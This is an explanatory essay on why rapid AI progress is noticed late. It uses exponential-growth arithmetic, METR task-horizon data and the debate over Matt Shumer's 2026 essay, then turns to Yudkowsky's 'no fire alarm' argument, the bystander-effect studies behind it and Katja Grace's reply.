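# How people notice, miss and respond to a fast-growing technology: early signals, expert warnings and historical comparisons in the case of AI

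## Why fast growth is easy to miss at first

A technology can improve or spread steadily and rapidly for years while only a few specialists follow it, then seem to everyone else to have arrived suddenly. People disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is now in such a period. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Matt Shumer (2026), the co-founder of an AI start-up, compared February 2026 with February 2020, when people stockpiling toilet paper because of a virus overseas seemed like cranks but were about three weeks ahead of everyone else. Nine days later, *Fortune*, which had carried the essay, published a reply by Chilson and Frazier (2026), *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*. They agreed that AI systems can now complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

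Forecasters also compare AI to older cases, such as the first aeroplanes, the discovery of nuclear fission, the slow electrification of factories, and investment bubbles. The excited minority was right in some of these cases and lost money in others. Much of the disagreement is about which case AI resembles. But part of it can be settled without evidence about AI, because it comes from how doubling works and from using the word "growth" for several different things.

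### Doubling, and where it stops

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant factor in each equal period of time. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the first chapter of the 1972 study of world population and resources *The Limits to Growth*, explains this with the example of a miser. If he hides $10 under his mattress every year, his hoard grows linearly, because he adds the same amount however much is already there. If he instead invests $100 at 7% a year, he earns $7 in the first year, $7.49 in the second and a little over $8 in the third, because the interest also earns interest.

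The most useful number for understanding such a process is its doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. In years, this is roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. Money earning 7% a year doubles in about ten years, and a population growing by 2% a year doubles in about 35. A quantity that starts at N₀ and has a doubling time D reaches N₀ × 2^(t/D) after time t.

The same chapter retells a French riddle for children. A water lily doubles in size every day and, if nobody cuts it back, will cover the whole pond in 30 days. The owner decides to leave it alone until it covers half the pond. That happens on day 29, which leaves him one day to act. The earlier days are more instructive, because on each of them the lily covers only half as much water as it will the next day.

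| Day | Share of the pond covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | about one millionth |
| 20 | 0.1% |
| 25 | 3% |
| 27 | 12.5% |
| 29 | 50% |
| 30 | 100% |

If a lily doubles in size every day and fills a pond on day 30, it covers only about a thousandth of the water on day 20. An owner who walks past that day and sees nothing worth his trouble is seeing the pond accurately. The plant's growth rate doesn't change in the last week, and it doubles on day 28 just as it did on day 8. The growth seems sudden because of how big the pond is and how big the lily has to get before it bothers people.

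Exponential growth is not always large or obviously fast. The mathematician Kit Yates (2021) illustrated this in a *BMJ* article, *The dangers of allowing exponential growth*, using the delta variant of Covid-19 in Britain. The consortium that sequenced virus samples there found two cases of the variant on 20 March 2021. Its next counts were 18, 60, 186 and 369, and by 1 May it had 735, which was 12% of the samples it sequenced. Yates writes that by then it was too late to stop the spread.

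One remedy is to count doublings instead of cases. If infections have gone from 500 to 1,000 in a week, 8,000 sounds remote, but the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski notes in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that it is only three doublings away, or three weeks if nothing changes. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about 1,000, and twenty by about a million.

Real growth, however, runs into limits. The usual model is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Its formula is L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and t₀ is the date at which the curve reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is k times the fraction of the ceiling still unfilled. A logistic curve therefore still grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of its ceiling, and at 90% when it is at 10%. The slowdown becomes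 plain only around the middle. Delta's share of British cases had to slow in this way, because a share that kept doubling weekly from 12% would have passed 100% in little more than three weeks. It stood at 99% when Yates wrote in mid-July.

For most of its early life, growth that will stop soon looks much like growth that will not, though statisticians have tried to tell them apart by fitting curves. While growth continues, a higher ceiling delays the date it is reached by less than one might expect. *The Limits to Growth* gives the example of chromium. Known reserves would have lasted 420 years at the rate of use of about 1970, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6% a year. With the same growth, a stock five times as large would last 154 years, which is little more than two doubling times longer.

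### Capability, use and effect

"Growth" in AI can refer to at least three things: capability (what the technology can do), use (how many people use it) and effect (what changes as a result). One can double while another hardly changes.

The task horizon, a common measure of AI capability, is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a research group that tests AI systems. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then estimated how long a task each model could complete half the time. The horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, a frontier OpenAI model in 2025. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon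 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and reported that the models of 2025 had kept to the earlier trend.

That measures what models do on a test. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the path from there to the economy in four steps: somebody invents a method, somebody builds a product on it, people and firms choose to use the product, and then organisations, laws and habits adapt. The four steps come from an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal" technology in the sense that it must go through the same steps as earlier technologies. Narayanan says in *AI as Normal Technology* that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

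Even measures of use can give conflicting impressions of how far a technology has spread. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their figure that about 40% of American adults used generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Two people reading the same survey could therefore report either that the technology had spread very widely or that it had barely started to spread. The figure is two years old, which is too old in this field to indicate present use. The critique accepts that capability can advance faster than reliability and that adoption is slow where safety is at stake, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these sound points to play down how much AI will matter.

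The claim that rapid growth is "already under way" can be true of AI's capabilities but false of its effects, and much of the argument about AI is between people who assert the first and people who deny the second. Shumer is alarmed, but he distinguishes between the two. He writes that the ability to cause large disruption could be here by the end of 2026 and that it will take "some time to ripple through the economy". Chilson and Frazier accept his premise about what the systems can do but dispute that the consequences he predicts follow from it. Further measurements of task horizons won't settle that dispute, because a model with twice the horizon won't necessarily have twice the effect.

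### How much earlier a close observer notices

Salience is how much attention the public and decision-makers pay to something. Suppose a growing technology becomes salient when it reaches a certain share of its potential reach (for example, when one in ten workers uses it), and someone who watches the field closely notices it at a much smaller share. How much earlier does that person notice it than the public and decision-makers do?

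Let the share at time t be s₀ × 2^(t/D), with D the doubling time. It reaches the watcher's threshold a at time D × log₂(a/s₀), and the public's threshold b at time D × log₂(b/s₀). Subtract the first from the second and the starting share s₀ drops out:

lead time = D × log₂(b/a)

With b at 1 in 10 and a at 1 in 10,000, the ratio is 1,000 and its logarithm to base 2 is 9.97, so the head start is about ten doublings. That is 30 days for an epidemic that doubles every three days and 40 months for a technology that doubles every four months. On the lily pond, it lasts from the end of day 16 to late on day 26. A logistic curve that levels off at 100% gives nearly the same result as the exponential (10.1 doublings instead of 10), because both thresholds lie well below the point where the curve bends.

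The formula depends only on a ratio, so it also works for quantities that have no natural ceiling. Suppose specialists take notice when AI systems can do half-minute tasks, and everyone else takes notice when the systems can do tasks that fill an eight-hour working day. Eight hours is 960 times half a minute, or just under ten doublings. At METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling, the specialists would notice nearly six years before everyone else.

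Extra vigilance adds less warning time than one might hope, because warning time depends on the logarithm of the ratio. A watcher who is ten times as sensitive gains only 3.3 more doublings, which is ten days in the epidemic and 13 months in the technology. If growth keeps its pace, the public, which notices at a share of one in ten, has only 2.3 doublings left before the share reaches a half. That is a week in the epidemic and about nine months in the technology. People who notice late have far more time when doubling takes months rather than days, which is a reason to be careful when comparing AI to a virus.

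All this assumes that people can see the quantity, that they can tell it is growing, and that it will keep growing, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

Secrecy can hide fast growth from people outside the AI companies. Shumer says that a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future of AI, and the systems they haven't released don't appear in public figures. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's regularly updated page of measurements, covers public models, and METR warns there that it lacks the capacity to measure all of them promptly and may skip some. An outsider who follows only that page will learn about advances late, and insiders who know sooner may be under contract not to discuss them.

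Very small counts are too noisy to show growth reliably. Delta's first two British cases were no sign of growth, since two travellers could have brought them in and infected nobody. The count then rose ninefold in a week, roughly tripled in each of the next two weeks, and only afterwards settled towards the weekly doubling that Yates describes. A doubling time fitted to the first fortnight would have been much too short. A careful observer can therefore tell that something is growing only some time after it first becomes visible, and this delay leaves less time to respond.

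Many things grow to one in 10,000 but never reach one in ten, so spotting them early gives no useful head start. *The Limits to Growth* projected a "desperate land shortage before the year 2000" if population growth and the land needed per person stayed as they were. The arithmetic was sound, but this condition, which the book stated openly, did not hold. Population growth slowed, farmers got more food from each hectare, and the year 2000 came without the shortage. Trudi Lang and Rafael Ramirez of the Saïd Business School in Oxford, who advise leaders on this kind of change, recommend taking exponential growth seriously but caution that nobody should extrapolate it without saying that it will peak.

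### Three views, and where they part

Most people who argue about AI's growth hold one of three views. The first, which is Shumer's, is that rapid growth is under way and most people are missing it. The second is that no sign will ever settle the matter in time, so anyone who waits for general agreement will wait too long. The third is that most observers are right to discount the warnings, because dramatic forecasts often fail and real effects take decades to work through an economy.

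All three are compatible with the arithmetic above. They part on matters of fact and judgement:

- **Whether people misjudge growth.** If they go wrong even with the figures in front of them, as psychologists have tried to establish by experiment, then the calm of the majority is poor evidence that nothing is happening. If they judge it tolerably well, their calm counts for something.
- **Whether early curves can be trusted.** Shumer treats the recent record as a trajectory that "only goes one direction". A sceptic sees the lower half of an S.
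- **Whether the people who warn deserve belief.** Those closest to a technology see it first, and they often have something to sell. Shumer's company builds its products on large AI models, and his essay urges readers to pay for a subscription to one. Neither fact makes him wrong about what he saw at work.
- **Which past episode applies.** Early Covid-19 teaches that a few weeks' delay can be ruinous. Electricity suggests that there will be decades in which to adapt, and a bubble that the excitement itself is the danger.
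- **Whether notice leads to action.** The lead-time formula ends at the moment when the public notices, as though the rest took care of itself. Lang and Ramirez report that leaders faced with exponential change tend to act too late and then overshoot, and they cite Britain's failure to expand community testing quickly enough early in the pandemic. Theirs is an adviser's impression, without figures behind it. If it holds generally, a head start of 40 months could pass with nothing done.

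## The view that rapid AI growth is under way and most people are missing it

Shumer posted his essay, "Something Big Is Happening", on X on 10 February 2026. Two days later X's counter showed 73 million views, according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), which warns that X's figures are not always reliable. @IT's *「今は嵐の前の静けさ」AI開発者が放つ警告* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, put the count above 80 million on 13 February. Many of those views will have come from people scrolling past, but the essay still introduced a large audience to an argument that people working in AI had been making to one another for years.

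Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), had made it in September 2025 in a blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made it in 2024, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it several times in 2026. Their shared argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI's capability is growing steadily, on a trend that people have measured.
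2. Most people judge AI by old or weak versions of it.
3. Public opinion therefore lags behind the technology, by an amount one can predict.

### The measured trend

The evidence for steady growth comes mostly from METR's task horizons. David Rein, who works on them, calls their upward trend "extremely robust" in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

Schrittwieser extrapolated this trend. Because METR's tasks come largely from software, he added a second measurement, GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in the same month as his post. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries, written by experienced professionals. Graders from the same occupations compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. Schrittwieser derived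 three forecasts from the two measurements.

| Schrittwieser's forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Models can work autonomously for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 |
| At least one model matches human experts across many industries | End of 2026 | OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 had equalled or beaten professionals in about 71% of GDPval comparisons |
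| Models frequently outperform experts on many tasks | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

By the measures he chose, his first two predictions came true early. He had also predicted faster progress than the old trend implied. METR's figure for the best model of August 2025 was then a little over two hours, and at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, models would not have reached eight hours until about September 2026.

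The measures are generous, though. METR's horizons assume a 50% success rate, which few managers would consider good enough for an employee to work autonomously. OpenAI reported the GDPval result for its own model, and the tasks are fully specified, so they don't test whether a model can work out what a client wants. Schrittwieser also expected 2026 to be a pivotal year for AI's spread through the economy, but neither measure covers how much AI is used.

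Amodei's claim is broader than a trend on two tests. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he described a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the noise of public debate. Glenn Lockwood quotes the passage warily in his notes on the essay. He thinks that calling progress jagged up close but smooth overall reinterprets AI's scaling laws (the finding that capability rises predictably with computing power), much as people reinterpreted Moore's law about computer chips so that it would still hold. If people can redefine a trend whenever it falters, no evidence can disprove it. This objection doesn't apply to Schrittwieser's first forecast, which gives a number of hours and a date. It applies more to his other two, because "many industries" and "frequently" are open to interpretation.

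### What Shumer saw at work

Shumer's own evidence is his experience of building apps with AI. He says he describes an app to it in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours, and comes back to find the app finished. The AI has written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through it as a user would, and fixed the problems it found. A couple of months earlier, he was still guiding it and making edits. In the longer original, quoted in Hindustan Times' *New York CEO's chilling warning goes viral*, he adds that the newest models make decisions that "feel like judgment" and show something that looks like taste.

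Steady improvement in a tool can change a job within two months. A programmer has to sit beside a tool that goes wrong every twenty minutes. If its errors become steadily rarer, he can eventually leave it running unattended, and his working day changes abruptly even though the tool has improved at the same pace as before.

Other programmers noticed something similar. The independent developer Simon Willison dates an "inflection point" to November 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI made coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own) noticeably more useful. One of his examples is Liquid, software that Shopify's head, Tobias Lütke, first wrote in 2005 to fill in web-page templates. Lütke returned to it with a coding agent, found dozens of small improvements, and made its main operations 53% faster. After the February releases, Fortune's *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's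 Claude spark coding revolution* (2026) described an online "existential crisis" among software engineers.

Shumer doesn't count how often the method succeeds or fails. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, calls the essay "weaponized hype" and objects that it contains no data and stumbles on reliability. Shumer writes in one place that the work needs no corrections and in another that it is "usually perfect", which is too vague for anyone who plans to leave for four hours. His word is also the only evidence of that reliability, and Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening* cites a *Guardian* report that he once wrongly announced a model as the world's "top open-source model". With Willison's support, his account is decent evidence that coding tools became good enough for a new way of working, but it can't show how fast they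 are improving.

### AI that helps to build AI

*Fortune*'s version of the essay left out a claim important to its argument. According to @IT's summary of the original, Shumer says AI companies made their models good at coding first because a model that writes code speeds up work on the next one. He cites OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), which describes that model as the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself".

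A press report, *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code*, calls headlines about a model that "built itself" an overstatement. OpenAI reported only that its staff had used the model to manage deployments, debug, and handle test results. Some other software firms now use such tools in much the same way.

By the autumn, the claim had become stronger. In January Amodei had written that AI might be only one or two years from autonomously building its successor. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry. He did not say how much faster AI was advancing, and outsiders mostly cannot inspect the work he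 was describing. But if his claim is true, the argument's first premise changes, because growth is no longer steady and anyone extrapolating from the older trend would expect too little.

Amodei concluded that companies must slow down. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he suggested in a second essay on 30 November that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

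### Two ways to misjudge a moving technology

Shumer thinks most people don't judge AI by what the best current models can do. Some tried ChatGPT in 2023 or early 2024, found that it made things up, and never went back. He says they were right about what they saw. Others use the free versions, which he says are more than a year behind the paid ones. He compares judging AI by these versions to judging smartphones by a flip phone. Still others have a good model but only ask it quick questions, as they would a search engine.

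Shumer contrasts a lawyer friend, who keeps finding reasons why AI won't work at his firm, with the managing partner of a large firm, who uses it for hours every day and finds it significantly better every couple of months. These are only two people, and Shumer doesn't say how many people rely on free versions or how much worse their results are on the same task. But readers can easily check the claim themselves, since a month of a paid version costs $20.

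Amodei describes a different mistake in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that people in his position could see where the exponential was going, while those who looked only at what AI could do at the time thought it resembled the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. Those people may have had up-to-date tools. They saw the present correctly but misjudged what would follow, like the owner of the lily pond on day 20. Schrittwieser similarly complains that people watch a model make mistakes in a program and conclude that models will never program well.

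People can correct an outdated impression of AI by spending twenty dollars and an afternoon trying the best current model. That won't show them what next year's model can do, so misjudging the pace of progress needs a different remedy. Someone who tries the model and finds a blunder may also come away more sceptical than before.

Shumer also overreaches. He says the debate about whether AI is really improving has ended, and that anyone still arguing otherwise hasn't used the current models, has an incentive to play them down, or is judging AI as it was in 2024. This ignores people who know the tools well and still have doubts. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, quotes a programmer who writes his own code and gives AI only narrow or annoying tasks, because he thinks he can't properly understand the code otherwise. Newport hears similar things from many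 people in the industry. He thinks handing all coding to AI is unsustainable at present, partly because the tools are unreliable and partly because junior developers who rely on them will never learn to design complex systems. Some doubters are therefore well informed, though their objections don't show that progress has stopped.

### How far behind is public opinion?

If capability doubles every D months, someone who judges it by a version L months old underestimates it by a factor of 2^(L/D). If free versions are a year behind, that factor is 3.3 with a doubling time of seven months and 8 with a doubling time of four months. For a person who last tried AI two years ago, the factors are 11 and 64. The factor stays the same as long as L and D do, but the absolute gap keeps growing.

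The lag can be predicted from L for the public at large, but none of these writers has measured L. Aschenbrenner came closest to estimating how many people were ahead. In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay of June 2024, he wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. He wrote that others had called them crazy, but they had trusted the trend lines and been right about the previous few years. His trend line combined growth in computing power with growth in the efficiency of algorithms. He extended it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do the work of an AI researcher, was strikingly plausible by 2027.

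His "few hundred" was an impression rather than a count, and is useful mainly as a record of how insiders saw themselves. Shumer, writing in 2026, includes tech workers in general among the people who can see what is happening.

Amodei's account of public opinion doesn't fit a constant lag. He wrote in January that every few months the public becomes convinced either that AI is "hitting a wall" or that some breakthrough will change everything. If opinion swings like this, people will sometimes overestimate the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he added that the evidence of AI's power had recently become "undeniable" and that many policymakers were more open to acting, though he feared their first steps were at least a year behind AI progress. That is an estimate of how late governments are, not a measurement of what the public believes. The argument supports a weaker conclusion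 than its proponents want, which is that many people's picture of AI is probably out of date by some unknown amount.

### What Shumer tells people to do

Shumer bases his advice on the idea that being early is the biggest advantage available. He tells readers to pay for a subscription, select the most capable model instead of the default, and try it on whatever takes up most of their working time. He says that readers who do this for an hour a day for six months will understand what is coming better than 99% of the people around them. He also recommends building up savings, being careful with new debt, and no longer steering children towards a standard professional career.

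Many sentences in the essay begin "I know", but Shumer was more cautious a few days later. In posts quoted by Hindustan Times' *CEO Matt Shumer defends his chilling essay on AI*, he said that he hadn't written it to scare anyone and that people deserved notice "even if there's a small chance" that things went as he expected. This position is much easier to defend, because an hour's practice and some savings do little harm if he is wrong, so even a modest probability justifies them. Turning a child away from medicine or law is harder to undo, so justifying it would require the confidence of the original essay.

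### Is software first, or is it special?

The privacy lawyer Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects that Shumer's evidence is "almost entirely personal". Shumer's supporters don't fully answer this objection, because nearly all of them write software too, and software may suit AI unusually well. Code is text, and a computer can immediately test whether it works, so a model in training can make millions of attempts and get clear feedback on each. Checking a legal strategy or a diagnosis takes more time and effort.

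Shumer replies that the change shows first in software because the AI companies chose to start there. Fast Company's *Why AI labs are betting big on AI coding* supports his claim about that choice, reporting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regard AI-written code as the fastest route to AGI as well as a source of revenue. If he is right, lawyers, accountants and doctors will experience in one to five years what programmers are experiencing now.

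But the companies' choice explains only why software is ahead. If coding improved quickly because computers can check code, the same effort will achieve less in trades where a person needs a week to check the work. GDPval is better evidence for Shumer's view than anything in his essay, since it covers 44 occupations and the models improved quickly on it. Amodei also asserts that AI has made similar gains in biology, finance, law and translation.

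None of that shows that an accountant or a lawyer can yet leave the office for four hours and come back to finished work. Shumer's best example from outside software is the managing partner, who says AI is like having a team of associates instantly available. He expects it to be able to do most of his job before long, but for now he spends hours every day working with it.

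## The view that no sign will settle the matter in time

Schrittwieser and Shumer assume that people who follow the measurements, or try the newest model, will come to agree with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that any evidence will persuade enough people before it is too late. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, and made this argument in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*.

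Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on its safety yet. He wrote that, in practice, they were proposing to wait for some unspecified event after which everyone would know AGI was close. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he said that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. He argued that anyone with a good reason to wait would have a schedule of what to start and when. He saw no such schedules and concluded that these people were procrastinating.

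### Smoke in a waiting room

Yudkowsky argues that people leave a building when they hear a fire alarm because the alarm makes it socially safe to leave. Nobody looks foolish for obeying a bell that everyone can hear. He couldn't remember a single alarm in his life that had turned out to be a real fire, and he considers smoke under a door better evidence, yet people hesitate when they see smoke.

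His evidence is an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley (1968) described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*. They asked people to fill in questionnaires in a room, then piped smoke in through a wall vent.

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One participant alone | 75% |
| Three participants, none of whom knew about the experiment | 3 groups out of 8 |
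| One participant with two actors who stayed calm | 10% |

Someone reported the smoke in 38% of the groups of three. If each member had been as likely to report it as a person alone, the figure would have been 1 − 0.25³, or 98%. Of the 24 people in those groups, one reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and only two more reported it later.

Yudkowsky attributes this to pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their worry while checking how others react, so each takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Only the groups of three real participants could show this effect, because the actors in the other trials had no worry to hide. Somebody who defers to two calm companions may even be behaving sensibly. The figure from the trials with actors, though the most dramatic in the table, is therefore the least relevant to AI.

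Such a group lacks common knowledge, meaning something that everyone knows, and knows that everyone else knows, and so on. If someone secretly gave each person a note saying that the other two were worried, each would know how the others felt but not that they had received notes too, so each might still wonder how it would look to get up. A bell that all three can hear would remove that doubt, because each would know that the others had heard it.

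Yudkowsky offers a test for telling this kind of hesitation from real uncertainty. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and feels that this is too uncertain to act on, should imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do about it. If acting now then feels much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what made him hesitate.

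### Embarrassment, or an honest mistake?

The participants who stayed in the smoke told Latané and Darley that they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. They didn't say they had been afraid of looking silly, and almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room. Unlike Yudkowsky, Latané and Darley therefore leaned towards the explanation that people are less likely to interpret an ambiguous event as dangerous when those around them seem relaxed.

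People may not know or admit why they stayed, so the interviews don't rule out embarrassment. Whether they were embarrassed or sincerely mistaken matters for AI. An alarm could give someone who suspects a fire the permission he needs to move despite his embarrassment, but someone who sincerely believes he is looking at steam needs to be shown that he is wrong.

People can also fail to act because they expect someone else to. Critelli and Keith, in *The Bystander Effect and the Passive Confederate*, distinguish this diffusion of responsibility from social influence and from inhibition in front of an audience. Darley and Latané had earlier shown it in an experiment where participants heard a person in another room apparently having a seizure. According to Macmillan's psychology textbook, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went to help within a minute. Among those who thought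 four others were listening, 31% tried to help before the seizure ended. The other listeners couldn't see the participants, so fear of looking foolish is a poor explanation.

Yudkowsky wrote that he had read a number of replications and variations of this research and that the effect was "blatant". In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* (2007), Manning, Levine and Collins criticise the story of the murder that inspired the research, but they call the bystander effect, the wider finding that people help less when others are present, one of the most robust phenomena in social psychology. Stalder (2008) observed that assessments of this research usually referred back to the early classics or to a single meta-analysis from 1981.

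There is less evidence for the smoke study itself. The psychologist Dominic Abrams filmed a rerun with real participants and recalls that people were always slower when they were with others, but his team never wrote it up.

Security camera footage of real emergencies is more encouraging than the laboratory results. *Bystander Effect*, an article on research by Richard Philpot and colleagues into public conflicts, reports that a victim is more likely to get help from somebody when more people are present, even though each person may be less likely to step in. The smoke study's results are compatible with this. One in eight of the people in groups reported the smoke. If people in bigger crowds reported it at the same rate and decided independently, a crowd of eleven would be about as likely as a lone person to include someone who reported it. The calculation fails if people hold back more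 as the crowd grows, but it suggests that a society of millions will include people who speak up. The experiment didn't test whether anybody would follow them.

### Why experts can't sound the alarm

Yudkowsky doubts that experts can give the warning that ordinary people can't, because the date of a breakthrough depends on the best knowledge in a field, while most people who comment on the field have only average knowledge. A researcher who can't see how to build AGI learns much less about the leading team's knowledge than about his own. Even the leaders may not know that a breakthrough is close until late. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who doubted powered flight and the nuclear chain reaction two or three years before achieving them.

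If nothing in public looks like AGI, that is still some evidence that nobody has it, because a secret lead of many years would be hard to build and hide. Outsiders can also follow METR's measurements of released models, a source they didn't have in 2017.

Researchers also tend to judge how distant a goal is by how hard the work feels with their present tools. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how long it takes before one computer science graduate can do in a week anything that the whole research community could once do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years, though the poll was casual and he didn't know the respondents' credentials. The exact number hardly matters. Companies pay frontier researchers to work on whatever is still difficult, so the work will feel difficult every year, including the last year before AGI.

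At one conference, Yudkowsky listened to a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that could put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other was Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and the panellist was confident they wouldn't reach 80% or 90%. A few months later, researchers had reached about 70%.

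Yudkowsky goes too far in thinking that people who know what will be impossible in ten years should have a list ready of what will be impossible in two. A builder can be sure that a cathedral won't be finished this decade without knowing which wall will go up next, and a panellist could likewise be sure about AGI while unsure about dishes. But the builder has plans that show how much work remains, and nobody had such plans for AGI. The panel's silence is therefore decent evidence that its confidence didn't come from a worked-out model of progress.

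He found the same problem in a survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave an even chance of it happening within 44 years. Others were asked nearly the same question about every *occupation*, and they gave 121 years. Part of the gap may come from the survey's design, because the second group had first dated the automation of several individual jobs and may have wanted the final date to come well after those. Even so, the gap makes both numbers hard to take seriously as forecasts.

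### Why no milestone settles it

Even if everyone agreed in advance that a particular milestone would be a warning sign, reaching it might not settle the matter. When a machine passes a milestone, people learn both that AI has advanced and that the task was easier than they thought. Machines also tend to master first the tasks whose difficulty people most overestimated. Some people had expected a computer chess champion to require progress towards general intelligence. Yudkowsky writes that when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that a computer could play chess without such progress.

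He thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, was more significant because it used fairly general methods. But he couldn't prove that to someone who thought Go had simply turned out to be easy. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two people both start out giving a 20% chance that AGI is less than ten years away. Both think that if AGI is that close, there was a 60% chance a machine would have won at Go by now. One thinks the chance was only 30% if AGI is further off, so the win raises her estimate to 33%. The other thinks Go is easy and puts that chance at 60% too, so his estimate stays at 20%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same match, and another match won't settle their disagreement.

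Yudkowsky expected people to remain about this uncertain until very near the end. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, as with rolling a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The roller should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Forecasting AGI could be similar if it depends on an unknown number of insights. The comparison fits a steadily rising measurement less well, because each doubling of the task horizon changes what an observer should expect next. But Schrittwieser forecast an eight-hour horizon less than a year ahead, and Yudkowsky had acknowledged that people can sometimes predict timing confidently a year or two out.

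Yudkowsky's essay also listed what prominent researchers said would convince them that AGI was imminent. They would have to see how to build it with the tools they had, stop finding their own jobs difficult, or be impressed by how clever a machine seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these signs would come too late to be useful, and described the last as AI "actually being an AGI already". He was too pessimistic, because the signs have arrived, at least in part, while people still dispute whether AGI is close. Many people found ChatGPT impressive in conversation years ago, and Shumer now says the main part of his job has become easy, though he builds apps and doesn't do AI research. But Yudkowsky was right that people would argue about what such signs meant.

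### Grace's reply: fire alarms are not how people escape fires

Katja Grace (2021), who works at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She accepts that people act less on a risk when others are watching, but disputes that they stay put until some signal frees them all to act at once. She thinks fire alarms that work this way hardly exist, even for fires.

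In Abrams's filmed rerun, an alarm rang while the room filled with smoke. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, and the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then responded very quickly to a fire warden. Grace also cites the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. An evacuation expert she quotes says diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for. Her collection of tweets from people ignoring alarms is weaker evidence, since some may have been ignoring drills.

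She thinks real alarms mostly help in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep. They give a cautious person a reason to leave besides his own fear, and they make a noise that even the bravest colleague wants to get away from. In schools and dormitories, they also carry the authority of whoever wrote the rule that everyone must leave, calmly and well in advance, when caution wasn't embarrassing. Most of these benefits come in degrees, and most could exist for AI. "Have you seen GPT-3?" was easier to say in 2021 than "AI scares me", and it could be useful without convincing everyone at once.

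Grace says other dangers have prompted much caution without any single moment of agreement. A few scientists worried about experiments that recombined DNA, and their concern grew, despite opposition from colleagues, and led to the Asilomar conference. For the ozone layer, the closest thing to an alarm was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, after which countries began to ban the chemicals responsible. But no one would have investigated if small groups hadn't already been worried. Even the bombing of Hiroshima, the most obvious candidate for an alarm in history, didn't lead Japan to surrender before the bombing of Nagasaki three days later. Grace admits that she knows only a little about some of these cases.

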